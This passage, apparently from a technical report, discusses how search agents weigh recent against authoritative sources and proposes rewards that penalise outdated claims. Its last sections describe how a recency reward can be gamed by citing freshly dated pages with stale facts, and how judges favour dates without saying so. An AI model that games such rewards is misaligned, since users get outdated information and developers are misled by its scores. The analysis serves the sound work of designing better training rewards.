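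Developers can train the use of evidence separately by fixing the search results. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, gave a model a question with pages that an agent had already retrieved, and trained only the final answer. Their judge works through up to six steps and stops at the first one the answer fails. It checks whether the main claim has a relevant citation, more than one supporting source, and sources that are independent of each other. It then checks whether the answer notices any conflict between the pages, attributes each side to its source, and weighs the sources by authority, recency and consistency. The number of the failed step becomes a label y, or 7 if the answer passes every step that applies, and the reward is

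R = (y − 1) / 6

If the retrieved pages include the news of Corran's closure and the answer ignores it, the answer fails at the fourth step or earlier and earns at most 0.5. An answer that reports both figures with their sources but doesn't weigh them properly can earn 0.83.

Training with this reward raised the average label from 2.83 to 4.19 on 512 sets of search results, as scored by a separate judge. So a model can learn to handle conflicting pages better without changing how it searches.

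This reward doesn't measure whether the agent searched well enough, because the judge gets only the pages the agent retrieved. If the agent finds two independent articles from early 2024 and both give 1,200, there is no conflict to notice, and an answer of 1,200 could earn the full reward of 1. *Search-G1* (2026) has a similar gap because it rewards an agent for relying on the evidence it retrieved, which may be outdated. As with the citation scores described earlier, catching this error requires evidence the agent didn't retrieve.

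## Weighing recent sources against authoritative ones

Even after an agent has dated its sources, the most authoritative one and the newest one may disagree. Suppose a user asks whether a café needs a licence to put tables on the pavement. The city's official page, from 2015, gives a rule that requires one. That rule took effect in 2015 and still applies. A blog post from last week gives the opposite answer because the blogger copied an older rule that the city repealed in 2015. The agent should trust the official page, even though it is older than the blog post.

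With Corran Pumps, it should do the reverse and use the local newspaper's headcount of 850, if the newspaper has reported the factory closure of May 2025. The company's 2023 accounts are a more authoritative source on headcount, but they predate the closure.

### Why the sources disagree

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* that the right way to handle conflicting sources depends on why they disagree. If some pages are out of date, the answer should rely on the newest information. If a page is simply wrong, it should rely on the more reliable source. If experts or commentators disagree, it should set out their views.

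The team, mostly at Google, collected 458 questions with about nine search results each, and annotators classified any conflicts. They attributed 62 conflicts to outdated information and only 5 to misinformation, perhaps because search engines rank misleading pages lower. These counts don't show how common each problem is on the web, since the team chose questions likely to produce conflicts, including some from FreshQA.

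An agent has to identify why sources conflict before it can apply the right rule. In *ConflictRAG*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses the newest source for conflicts caused by changes over time and a credibility score for conflicts over facts. The system answered 71.4% of 500 test questions correctly, but 63.5% when the team removed the classification step and treated every conflict as factual. The classifier was right about 74% of the time, but the team had inserted the conflicts artificially, so real ones may be harder to classify.

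### Questions that favour recency or authority

For a breaking event, the newest source may be the only useful one. On the morning after an election, a newspaper may have the new results while the official website still has the old ones. But early reports contain more mistakes than later ones, so the agent should state the time of the report and check the claim again before it finishes.

On questions of settled science, a source's authority matters more than its date. Whether drinking water with meals harms digestion doesn't depend on the year, so an older page from a major hospital is stronger evidence than a new lifestyle blog. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested how much authority helps in answering 120 yes/no questions on subjects prone to misinformation, such as medicine and current affairs. Each question came with ten web pages, deliberately chosen from both prominent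 and obscure sites.

Qwen3 14B, a small open model, answered 58% of the questions correctly when it had all ten pages. The team then gave it only the page that scored highest on one criterion:

| Criterion for choosing the page | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the question | 52% |
| Usefulness for answering it | 60% |
| Authority of the source | 77% |

Filtering by authority also worked best for the other four models. But the filter used only each source's web address, so it couldn't distinguish a current rule from a repealed one on the same government website. The benchmark's main measure of a site's authority, PageRank, depends on links from other important pages. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that PageRank can be slow to recognise new sources and can underrate specialist blogs and official sites with few links.

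Answering a question about the law in force requires an authoritative text that is valid on the relevant date, whatever its age. In the café example, the 2015 page is as good as one published today.

The official source may be the wrong one for questions that depend on first-hand experience. A manufacturer can state a phone's battery capacity, but a reviewer who has used the phone for a month is a better source on whether a charge lasts a day.

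### Baidu's source assessment

Baidu's older search ranking judged authority only by the type of website. Zhong and colleagues point out that, on how often someone can take ibuprofen, a physician may be as suitable a source as Beijing's health commission, but would get a lower score. Their newer assessment also considers the question:

1. Government sites get level 3, company sites level 2, verified individuals level 1 and other individuals level 0. Government and company sites normally pass without further checks.
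2. For an individual, the system assigns the question to one of 29 subject areas and compares it with the person's field. Only a full match passes.
3. The system then checks the person's profile, including qualifications, past publications, audience and posting habits.
4. If the user explicitly asks for an official source, only official sources are eligible.

Under this assessment, a phone reviewer with over 100 million followers and a long record of reviewing iPhones is an acceptable source on whether the iPhone 16 Pro is worth buying. The upgrade raised the share of answers that passed Baidu's automatic evaluation by 5.2 percentage points. In blind comparisons, people preferred the new answers more often than the old ones, by 2.7 points.

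The assessment has weaknesses. A large audience is poor evidence of accuracy, and companies can pass automatically even on subjects where they have a reason to exaggerate. A company's website may also list an outdated headcount, so even when a source passes, the claim's date still needs to be checked.

### Freshness and authority in SourceBench

If authoritative pages were generally older, an agent would have to choose between authority and recency. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this from 100 questions and 12 systems: eight language models, three AI search tools and Google. It gives each of 3,996 sources eight scores from 1 to 5, for relevance, factual accuracy, objectivity, freshness, owner accountability, author accountability, website authority and layout clarity.

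Freshness had almost no correlation with any of the other scores. An agent therefore can't assume that an authoritative page is fresh, but it doesn't usually have to give up one for the other. GPT-5's sources had the highest average for website authority (4.74) and the third-highest for freshness (4.49).

The trade-off does appear for some types of question. Fact-checking questions had the most trusted sources and the least recent ones. Shopping questions had the most recent sources, and questions from the forum Quora had recent sources that were less objective. Each type had only 20 questions, so these differences are less certain than the overall result.

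The automatic judge also made its largest errors on freshness. On 45 pages that two graduate students had graded by hand, its freshness scores were off by an average of 0.91 points, compared with 0.56 for relevance, the next-largest error. (The paper's text describes all the errors as within 0.5 points, which contradicts its table.) Errors this large could hide a weak correlation between freshness and the other scores. They are also a problem for an agent that has to choose between two pages, because the errors can't average out in a single comparison.

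Under the scoring instructions, a page gets 5 for freshness if somebody updated it within the past year, even if it first appeared in 2012. The old magazine article about Corran would get full marks because of its new photograph. The score therefore mostly measures when a page was last edited, and we can't tell from it whether authoritative pages are more likely to contain current facts.

### Adding the scores together

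Many systems combine such scores into a weighted sum. Chin (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Deep Research with Large Language Models*, describes a research system that ranks search results by

Q = 0.4 · relevance + 0.3 · authority + 0.2 · freshness + 0.1 · completeness

Government and court websites get an authority score of 1, recognised industry platforms 0.85 and general sources 0.5. Suppose both pages about café tables are fully relevant and complete, and the system judges freshness by publication date:

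| | City's page from 2015 | New blog post with the repealed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1 | 1 |
| Authority | 1 | 0.5 |
| Freshness | 0 | 1 |
| Completeness | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **0.80** | **0.85** |

The blog wrongly ranks above the city's page, even though authority has more weight than freshness. Since no source scores below 0.5 for authority, the blog loses only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for authority, while the city's page loses the full 0.2 for its age. The city's page would need a freshness score above 0.25 to rank first.

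Chin's system also checks for contradictions between sources, but it resolves them by favoring the more recent source first, then the more authoritative one, then the claim with more independent confirmation. It would therefore choose the blog again.

Wang and colleagues calculate their weights from the data instead. They score sources on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency, and give more weight to criteria on which the sources differ more. Authority got the largest weight (0.312) and recency the second largest (0.245). On 200 human-labelled factual conflicts, this method picked the right source 82.7% of the time, compared with 75.6% for fixed weights and 71.2% for equal ones.

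The method could still fail on the café question. For two sources, let p be the first source's share of their combined score on a criterion. Before the system scales the weights to add up to 1, the criterion's weight is

1 + [p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)] / ln 2

The authority scores of 1 and 0.5 give p = 2/3 and a weight of 0.08, while the freshness scores of 0 and 1 give p = 0 and a weight of 1. Freshness would count about 12 times as much as authority, so the blog would win by more than before. The formula weights a criterion by how much the sources differ on it, which may have little to do with how much the criterion matters for the question.

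### Letting the weakest score decide

Baidu's system gives each page a 1 or a 0 on three tests: whether the source is suitable, whether the information still applies, and whether its factual claims are correct. The page's overall score is the lowest of the three:

score = min(source, time, facts)

The test of time compares the page's content time with the expiry boundary. The city's page passes because nothing has replaced the 2015 rule, and it scores 1 if it also passes the other two tests. The blog post fails because its information dates from before the change, so it scores 0 and now correctly ranks below the city's page, even if the blogger counts as a suitable source.

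Part of this improvement comes from scoring freshness by whether a rule is still in force. If Chin's formula gave a freshness score of 1 to a current rule and 0 to a repealed one, the city's page would beat the blog by 1.00 to 0.65. But a repealed rule on an official website could still score 0.80, which would beat the 0.77 total of a page with the current rule that scored 0.5 for authority, 0.8 for relevance and 1 for the rest. Under the minimum rule, high scores for authority and relevance can't make up for a repeal.

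The drawback is that one wrong judgment can discard a good source. If each test correctly passes a good page 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all three pass it only 86% of the time. The factual test is especially strict because it requires outside evidence for every checkable claim that contributes to the answer. If a good page has ten such claims and the system has a 95% chance of confirming each, the page passes the factual test 60% of the time and all three tests 54% of the time.

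This strictness is a particular problem for breaking news. The system treats a claim as unreliable if it can't find enough evidence either way, so the first report of Corran's factory closure could fail because no other source has confirmed it yet. The old headcount of 1,200, which the company's accounts support, could still pass if the system hasn't updated its expiry boundary.

The factual test can also accept false claims. Zhong and colleagues describe a case in which many pages attributed the same opinion of Wuyi University to Zhang Xuefeng, a Chinese education adviser, without any verifiable statement from him. The system could count these repetitions of one false claim as confirmation. It could also accept an outdated figure that many websites have copied.

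Adding the factual test still raised the share of answers that passed Baidu's automatic evaluation by 3.9 points, and people preferred the new answers by 4.2 points. The experiments measure each component's effect separately, but none compares the minimum rule with a weighted sum, so the case for the minimum rule rests mainly on its logic. The rule seems best suited to clear failures, such as a confirmed repeal. When a judgment is uncertain, the agent should search again before discarding the page.

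### Using a recent source as a lead

An agent can also use a new but weak source to decide what to look up next. *VeriTrace* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that scores relevance and credibility separately because they call for different next steps. If the sources are credible but off topic, the agent broadens its search. If they are relevant but weak, it looks for the same information in primary or official sources, and one confirmation is enough.

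But the system combines relevance with currency, its measure of whether a page is recent enough for the question:

combined score = 0.3 · currency + 0.7 · relevance

Currency and relevance are each scored from 1 to 5, and a page with a combined score of 3.5 or more counts as relevant. A page with the lowest score for currency and the highest for relevance gets 3.8. If it were the only page found and its source were credible, the agent would continue with similar sources instead of looking for a newer one. A separate score for currency would let the agent detect this case.

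An agent could use recent sources as follows:

1. **Look for signs of change.** The agent searches recent pages for news that the fact may have changed, such as a factory closure, a new law or a retraction.
2. **Find the responsible source.** This is whoever decides or records the fact, such as the city for its licensing rules or the company for its headcount.
3. **Compare the dates.** If the official source confirms the change, the agent cites it. If the official information dates from before the reported change, it can neither confirm nor refute the news. If it dates from afterwards and still gives the old answer, the agent should normally keep that answer.
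4. **Report what remains uncertain.** If there is no official confirmation, the agent gives both versions with their dates and sources.

In the café example, the blog post would prompt the agent to search the city's current rules and find that the blogger had copied a repealed one. The weak source would add a search but wouldn't change the answer. Similarly, a news article about the delay to the EU AI Act's duties could lead an agent to the amending regulation.

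After reading the newspaper's report, the agent could look for Corran's 2025 accounts. If these weren't available, it could write, "Corran Pumps employed 1,200 people at the end of 2023, according to its accounts. A local newspaper reported in May 2025 that 850 would remain after a factory closure."

Some questions, such as whether a phone's battery lasts a day in normal use, have no authoritative source. The agent then needs several independent accounts, and it should count ten articles based on the same press release as one account.

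## Building the temporal check into the reward

To build a temporal check into a reward, a developer has to split each report into claims, look up those that may have changed, and withhold the citation score from outdated claims presented as current. Published systems carry out most of these steps separately, but no published reward seems to combine them for an agent that writes reports. The four verdicts and the combined reward described here are therefore a proposal that nobody has yet used to train an agent.

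### Published rewards that score timeliness

The closest published reward trains a model that chooses pages for a research agent to read. In *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 writes criteria for each search query, with weights from 1 to 5. Some criteria check timeliness, meaning that a page fits any period named in the query or is recent enough for it. A judge scores each chosen page on these criteria from 0 to 1. The reward is the weighted average of the scores on all the criteria, where the score on a timeliness criterion is the mean across the chosen pages.

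An outdated page lowers the reward only slightly under this formula. Suppose the model chooses five pages, one of them outdated, and timeliness has a weight of 3 out of 15. The timeliness score falls from 1 to 0.8, so the reward falls by 3/15 × 0.2 = 0.04. The trained model helped the agent, which averaged 60.1 on four research benchmarks, compared with 54.0 when it used the search results unchanged. But Liu and colleagues didn't test the timeliness criteria separately, and the reward doesn't cover what the agent writes about the pages.

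The reward from Zhao and colleagues covers the written answer, and its last step includes recency. But only six of 256 real answers from a Tencent assistant reached that step with a conflict to resolve.

Other rewards that include a term for time are used to train systems that search records of past conversations. *Memory-T1* (2025) scores temporal consistency as well as accuracy and finding the right evidence, and tries weights between 0.1 and a third for temporal consistency. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) has separate rewards for recognising that a question depends on time and for choosing the right period, because a system can reach a correct answer from the wrong period. Both methods need training data that includes the correct period for each question, which developers rarely have for research on the open web.

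### From a report to a list of lookups

A full temporal check has six steps:

1. **Split the report into claims.** The citation reward from Shao and colleagues already does this. Each claim should contain one fact, because "Corran Pumps, founded in 1962, employs 1,200 people" combines a fact that can't change with one that can. The software also has to keep any date that applies to the claim. If a paragraph begins "At the end of 2023" and a later claim loses those words, the claim will wrongly look current.
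2. **Mark the claims presented as current.** *Mind2Report* (2026), which describes a system that writes business reports, has a prompt for a similar judgment. It passes older material that is still useful and has a clear date, and fails outdated material that describes current conditions. The prompt is for source material, so applying it to finished claims would be new.
3. **Estimate the chance of change.** Several systems do this. *Chronofy* (2026) uses an exponential formula like the one described earlier, and limits confidence in an answer to the validity of its weakest piece of evidence. *STALE* (2026), a test of whether agents recognise outdated memories, uses a prompt that estimates the latest date on which a fact could still apply.
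4. **Run the right lookup.** For a scientific paper this is the retraction database, for a law the version in force, and for a statistic the archive of vintages. A headcount needs a search for recent news and then for the official source.
5. **Return a verdict.** Zhong and colleagues split each generated answer into claims, search for evidence on each, and label it corroborated, contradicted or unresolved. They use the labels to improve Baidu's search system, not to train a research agent.
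6. **Combine the verdict with citation support.** This step is new.

The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) from StepFun, a Chinese AI company, describes a group of AI agents that performs much of this sequence. One agent extracts the facts to verify, a second decides what type of source each one needs, and a third searches. A fourth changes the plan as results come in, and a fifth gives a verdict of "support", "refute" or "doubtful". StepFun uses these agents to produce training examples, but the reward in its reinforcement learning comes from a judge that applies a checklist to the final report.

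The estimate in the third step should only decide whether to run a lookup. *ICBCBench* (2026), a test of financial research, converts a source's age directly into a timeliness score. That would lower the score of an old page even if its information is still right, whereas a lookup can confirm that the information still holds. Corran's headcount has probably changed since the end of 2023, which is a good reason to search but doesn't prove that the old figure is wrong.

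### The four verdicts

Labels such as "contradicted" and "refute" don't distinguish an old figure that has its date from an old figure presented as current. Readers can see the age of the first but not of the second, so the reward needs separate verdicts:

| Verdict | Example from 5 December 2026 | Earns its support score? |
|---|---|---|
| Current | "Corran Pumps employs 850 people", which a company page from November 2026 confirms | Yes |
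| Outdated but correctly dated | "Corran Pumps employed 1,200 people at the end of 2023" | Yes |
| Outdated and presented as current | "Corran Pumps employs 1,200 people", when the judge has found news of the closure | No |
| Undetermined | "Corran Pumps employs 1,200 people", when the judge finds nothing newer than the old article | No |

A claim that is very unlikely to have changed counts as current without a lookup. The judge should call a claim outdated only if it supplies the newer fact, its date and the page it comes from. If the judge can only show that the source is old, the verdict should be "undetermined".

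To count as correctly dated, a revised figure also needs the date of its estimate, and a claim from a retracted paper has to mention the retraction.

The second verdict can reward a claim that doesn't answer the user's question, so the rubric should include a criterion such as "gives the current headcount".

### The combined reward

For a report with n claims, the combined reward is

R = (1/n) · Σ sᵢ · tᵢ

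where sᵢ is the support score of claim i (1, 0.5 or 0), and tᵢ is 1 for the first two verdicts and 0 for the others. Because the formula multiplies the two, a current claim without support earns nothing, and neither does a well-supported claim that is outdated and presented as current.

Suppose reports A and B each make ten claims. All of A's claims are supported, but three are outdated and presented as current. Nine of B's claims are supported, and all ten are current.

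| | Support alone | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|
| Report A | 10/10 = 1.0 | 7/10 = 0.7 |
| Report B | 9/10 = 0.9 | 9/10 = 0.9 |

If GRPO compared these two reports, the support score would reinforce A and the combined reward would reinforce B. Report A could reach 1.0 by updating its three outdated claims or by dating them correctly.

The combined reward also needs enough weight in the total reward. In the *DeepRubric* reward from Zhu and colleagues, the marks for support make up 12% of the total. If the combined reward replaced them, the three outdated claims would lower report A's total by 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.036, about as much as two calls to a search tool add. A developer who wants the agent to avoid outdated claims would probably have to raise that 12%.

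### When the checker is wrong

A checker that is usually right can still produce mostly false alarms, because most claims aren't outdated. Suppose 100 of 1,000 supported claims are outdated but presented as current. A checker that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest will flag 80 outdated claims and 90 good ones, so only 47% of its flags will be right.

The reward would still favour the better report, B, on average. A good claim keeps its support score 90% of the time and an outdated one 20% of the time, so report A would average 0.69 and report B 0.81. If the checker's errors are independent, B would score higher in 71% of comparisons, A would score higher in 11%, and they would tie in the rest.

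The errors do limit how large the penalty should be. Suppose a flagged claim loses its support score and a further k points. On average, a good claim that the judge looks up earns 0.9 − 0.1k and an outdated one earns 0.2 − 0.8k. With k = 3, a correct current headcount would earn only 0.6, while the company's founding year, which needs no lookup, would earn 1. The agent could learn to write about history instead of the present. More than half of the penalties would also fall on good claims. Losing the support score, with k = 0, is therefore a sensible limit for a single check. (If the reward added up the claims instead of averaging them, k would have to be at least 0.25. Otherwise the agent would gain on average by adding outdated claims.)

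Flags also become less reliable as the agent improves. If training reduces the share of outdated claims from 10% to 2%, the same checker will flag 16 outdated claims and 98 current ones per 1,000, so only 14% of its flags will be right. A penalty that was reasonable at the start of training could be too harsh by the end.

There are two ways to make the flags more reliable. The developer can run a second check on flagged claims and penalise only those that fail both, or look up only the claims most likely to have changed. The table assumes that the 300 likeliest claims include 90 of the 100 outdated ones, and that the errors in the two checks are independent:

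| Procedure, per 1,000 claims | Checks | Outdated claims caught | Good claims flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every claim once | 1,000 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Check every claim, then recheck flagged ones | 1,170 | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Check the 300 likeliest claims once | 300 | 72 | 21 | 77% |
| Check the 300 likeliest, then recheck flagged ones | 393 | 58 | 2 | 96% |

Choosing which claims to check saves money and removes most of the false alarms. A second check removes more, but it misses some of the outdated claims that the first check caught. It also helps less if it repeats the first check's mistakes. If half of the 90 false alarms recur, only 59% of the remaining flags are right. The second check should therefore use a different search service or model.

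The 80% and 10% are assumptions, and a developer would have to measure the real rates on claims that people have checked. The real rates could be worse, since the judge that Jin and colleagues tested made its largest errors when scoring freshness.

### Scoring "undetermined"

Published systems differ in how they treat missing evidence. In Baidu's system, Zhong and colleagues don't count an unresolved claim as correct. *CompareDR* instructs its judge not to treat a lack of verified sources as proof that a statement is false, and not to lower a score only because it has found no new evidence.

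How the formula treats undetermined claims can change a score a lot. A report with seven current claims and three undetermined ones, all supported, scores 0.7 if the undetermined claims count as zero and 1.0 if the formula leaves them out.

Counting undetermined claims as zero is less harsh than it seems, because the agent can avoid the loss. It can date the claim, as in "Corran Pumps employed 1,200 people at the end of 2023", which earns its support score whether or not the headcount has changed since. It could also cite a recent page that confirms the figure, which would save the judge a search. If the formula left undetermined claims out, the agent would have less reason to do either.

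The exception is a lookup that fails for technical reasons, such as a database not responding. The agent can't prevent this, so the formula should leave the claim out of both the total and n.

### A judge with or without search tools

A judge without search tools, such as the one Zhao and colleagues used, can catch an agent that found the news of Corran's closure and ignored it, but not one that never found the news.

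This limit may matter less than it seems, because in the tests by Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had already retrieved the evidence it needed in most of its failures. A judge reading the same pages could have caught many of those errors. But if the reward gives an agent no reason to search again, the agent may retrieve only the old article, and the judge would have nothing to compare it with.

*CompareDR* describes a compromise in which the judge may request one narrow search per criterion, and only if the result could change the score. Software first opens any links in the relevant part of the report, then searches the web. A training reward could use the same order and also check local copies of databases, such as the list of retractions, before searching the web.

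To see what the searches might cost, take the training run in *DeepRubric*, which produced 72,000 reports in groups of eight for a total cost of about $1,700. Suppose each report has 40 claims, eight of them likely enough to have changed to need a lookup, and each lookup costs half a cent:

| Lookups | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 2,880,000 | $14,400 |
| Only claims likely to have changed | 576,000 | $2,880 |
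| The same, sharing results within each group of eight reports | 180,000 | $900 |

The last row assumes that the eight reports on a question together contain 20 different claims to look up. Even then, the lookups would raise the cost of the run by about half, not counting the cost of a model to read the results. The developer could reduce the cost further by checking a random quarter of the claims in each report. The average score would stay the same, but individual scores would vary more.

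The judge can be a small model. Liu and colleagues list the cost of using GPT-5.1 as a limitation of their method and plan to train a specialised model instead. Zhao and colleagues have already trained one for their own reward. It has 4 billion parameters and gave the right overall label to 83.9% of 1,160 test answers. A model 80 times its size labelled 86.6% correctly but wrote 6.4 times as much text. Efficiency matters here because a single training run needed about 300,000 calls to the judge. The small judge doesn't search, though, so its accuracy might not carry over to one that does.

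### The judge's clock

The judge needs the date of the report. Without it, the judge may default to a date near the end of its training data and mark a newer fact as wrong. If a developer scores the report again months later, the judge also has to ignore anything published after the report's date.

Filtering pages by their stated dates isn't fully reliable, because those dates can be missing or wrong. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, avoids this problem by running the searches when it poses the question and saving the results. A developer can likewise run the judge's lookups on the day of the report and save the results.

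The judge should use the date when information became public, which may be later than the change itself. Suppose Corran dismisses 50 people on 4 December and announces it on 10 December. A report dated 5 December that gives the old headcount is wrong, but no search could have shown this. Penalising the agent for the error would only add noise to its training.

Some facts will change between the day the agent writes the report and the day somebody uses it. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) divides the age of evidence into two parts:

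t_a − t_v = (t_d − t_v) + (t_a − t_d)

where t_v is when somebody last verified the evidence, t_d is when the model decides and t_a is when somebody acts. If an agent checks a price on 28 November, finishes its report on 5 December and the user buys on 20 December, the price is 22 days old at the time of purchase. The agent could have removed the first seven days by checking again before it finished, but not the other 15. The reward should therefore ignore changes after the date of the report.

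The rubric can, however, include a criterion for mentioning changes that have already been announced, because the agent could have found them. In the earlier example, £40 is still the right passport fee on 5 December, but a user who applies in January will pay £55. A company that runs a research agent could also send the user a correction after the report is finished, as long as it arrives while the user can still change their decision.

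### Rewarding the report or the act of checking

The combined reward scores only the finished report. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes several decisions that reinforcement learning can improve, including when to search, how to phrase the query and how to use the results. The combined reward covers all of these with one score, which standard GRPO applies equally to every step.

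This gives the agent only a weak reason to check any one claim. Suppose 10% of claims are outdated, and the agent fixes every outdated claim it checks. With the error-prone judge described above, fixing an outdated claim raises its average score from 0.2 to 0.9. Checking a random claim therefore raises its expected score by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, which adds 0.007 to the score of a report with ten claims. If the combined reward makes up 12% of the total, the check adds less than 0.001 to the total. By comparison, each of the first six tool calls in *DeepRubric* earns about 0.017.

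A process reward instead gives credit to individual steps. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that keeps a record of the evidence found so far for each rubric criterion. When the agent opens a page, the judge scores how much the page adds to that record. The search that led to the page shares the credit. The system rescales this credit and adds it to the usual GRPO signal for the step. The trained agent averaged 61.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for a version rewarded only for its final reports.

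Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, avoid adding a separate reward because it would make training more sensitive to the judge's errors. Their judge decides whether each search found new, relevant evidence and whether the agent reasoned correctly. The mark p is 1 if both are true and 0 otherwise. In a successful attempt with m searches, search t gets the GRPO signal multiplied by

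m · exp(α · pₜ) / Σ exp(α · pⱼ)

where the sum covers all m searches and α sets how strongly the useful ones stand out. Suppose an agent makes four searches and only one finds the news of Corran's closure. With α = 1, that search gets 1.9 times the usual signal and each of the others gets 0.7 times. The average over the four searches stays the same.

If the final answer is wrong, all searches get equal weight, because a sensible search can fail when the information isn't there. A model trained with this method answered 31.4% of a set of hard questions correctly, compared with 29.9% for ordinary GRPO. The judge agreed with human experts on 95% of its marks, though the comparison covered only 97 searches.

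The gain was larger in *Dr.Credit*, but the two experiments used different tasks, so they don't show which method is better. For temporal checks, sharing out the existing signal seems safer, because a useful search then can't make up for a bad report. A checker whose flags are right only half the time is also a poor basis for a separate reward.

Either method would need a change, because both give credit for new evidence. Most temporal checks confirm that a claim still holds, and a judge could easily treat such a search as redundant. The judge should count a page as new evidence if its content time is later than that of the page already cited, even if both give the same figure. *STAMP* (2026) describes how to credit the search or reading step that first found a verified piece of evidence, and a developer could apply this method to the newer pages.

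The credit should also depend on whether the page confirms or corrects a claim in the final report. Giving credit for every search that looks like a check would be simpler, but an agent could then earn it by looking up facts that never change.

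## How a recency reward can be satisfied by outdated information

A developer who finds the lookups in the combined reward too expensive might instead reward the agent for citing recent pages, since software can read a page's date almost instantly. Training on that reward could lead the agent to cite newer pages without making the facts in its reports any more current.

Suppose the reward halves the value of a citation for every year of the page's age. An agent looking for the headcount of Corran Pumps finds three pages:

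| Page | Headcount | Age on 5 December 2026 | Recency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine article, 14 March 2024 | 1,200 | 996 days | 0.15 |
| Newspaper report on the factory closure, 12 May 2025 | 850 | 572 days | 0.34 |
| Business directory that copied the magazine's figure, 30 November 2026 | 1,200 | 5 days | 0.99 |

The directory scores almost three times as much as the only page with the right number.

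### Adding false dates to unchanged text

A date can also affect the rest of the score, because language models sometimes treat a newer page as more relevant. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested this on 129 search queries with 100 passages each:

1. A model ranked the passages by relevance, without dates.
2. The team put an invented publication date in front of each passage and left the text unchanged. The lowest-ranked passage got 1 January 2025, and each passage above it got a date one year earlier, so the top passage got 1926.
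3. The same model ranked the passages again.

A model that ignored the dates would keep the same order, while one that followed only the dates would nearly reverse it. In a separate test, four of the models chose between two passages that human assessors had graded equally relevant. The team then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked the models to choose again.

| Model | How much newer the top ten became, in two collections | Largest move by one passage | Choices that flipped, on average |
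|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.9 and 4.8 years | 93 places | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.2 and 3.0 years | 95 places | Not tested |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.8 and 2.2 years | 83 places | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.0 and 2.8 years | 81 places | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 and 1.9 years | 86 places | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 and 1.4 years | 79 places | Not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.8 and 1.5 years | 87 places | 9% |

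All seven models moved passages with newer dates into the top ten. The dates were one year apart, so the largest shift, 4.78 years, means the passages in the new top ten had ranked 4.78 places lower on average before the dates appeared. A complete reversal of the ranking would have produced a shift of 90 years, so relevance still mattered far more than the dates.

The design probably exaggerates the effect. The original top ten passages were given the ten oldest dates, so any change in the top ten, even a random one, made its dates newer on average. In the test with pairs, the passage chosen first always got the older date, so every switch counted as a preference for the newer one. Fang and colleagues don't report a second ranking without dates, which would have shown how much the order changes on its own.

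### Later tests, and judges that see dates

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairer test of six models acting as judges. Each judge compared two answers, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and then compared them again with the labels swapped. On factual questions, GPT-4o picked an answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the 2025 label, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 13 points more often. Four of the six judges never mentioned the dates in their explanations, so a developer who checked for bias by reading a judge's explanations would probably have missed it.

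In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models an old and a new version of a Wikipedia page and asked about a day when the new version was already online. Each version had its true revision date and an assigned collection date, the day somebody supposedly downloaded it. The collection date has no bearing on which version is current. But when the team swapped the two collection dates so that the old version's matched the day in the question, the accuracy of five open models fell by 38 to 51 points. Telling the models to ignore collection dates hardly helped. Newer models seem to do better. On a smaller set of pages, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost about 2 points at most.

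The open models favored the date that matched the question, which wasn't always the newest, so this is a related weakness and not a direct replication. It still matters for training because developers often choose small, cheap models as judges. If such a judge is given the dates when it scores relevance, a page with a new date and old text could gain from both the recency term and an inflated relevance score.

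### New dates on old pages

Publishers have a reason to make pages look recent, since search engines and readers often prefer recent pages. They can do this by changing only the date, fixing a typo, replacing "2025" with "2026" in the title, or posting the old text at a new address. Google (2019) advises publishers to show a clear date but not to "artificially freshen" a story without adding significant information.

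On-Page.ai's *Websites Caught Lying About Their Last Updated Date* (2026) estimates how common the practice is. The company collected 370 results from the first page of Google for 50 searches. It found 89 pages that claimed an update in the past year and had an archived copy from before it, then compared the two versions sentence by sentence:

| Sentences that changed | Pages |
|---|---|
| Under 2% ("date-only") | 41 (46%) |
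| 2% to 10% ("cosmetic") | 13 (15%) |
| Over 10% ("genuine") | 35 (39%) |

One guide to savings accounts had five different modification dates in three months, all with the time 11:00:50. Between two of its versions, 134 of 137 sentences stayed the same, and the other three differed only in the date, which went from "as of July 10, 2026" to "as of July 17, 2026".

The 46% may be too high because the comparison ignores edits that change only a number. If the magazine had corrected Corran's headcount from 1,200 to 850, the update would have counted as date-only. The comparison also ignores short table cells, where a savings guide would probably list its interest rates. On-Page.ai also sells tools for improving search rankings, including one that refreshes old pages. The result is good evidence that many claimed updates leave the text unchanged, but weaker evidence that nobody checked the facts.

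Google's AI summaries cited 24 of the 41 pages where only the date had changed and 18 of the 35 where the content had been updated. With so few pages, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the summaries showed no sign of avoiding pages with misleading dates.

Old text republished at a new URL can also reach an agent. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes experiments in which AI search tools cited new posts on websites they often cite and used those posts in their answers. Many of these websites let anyone with an ordinary account publish.

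### Shortcuts an agent could learn

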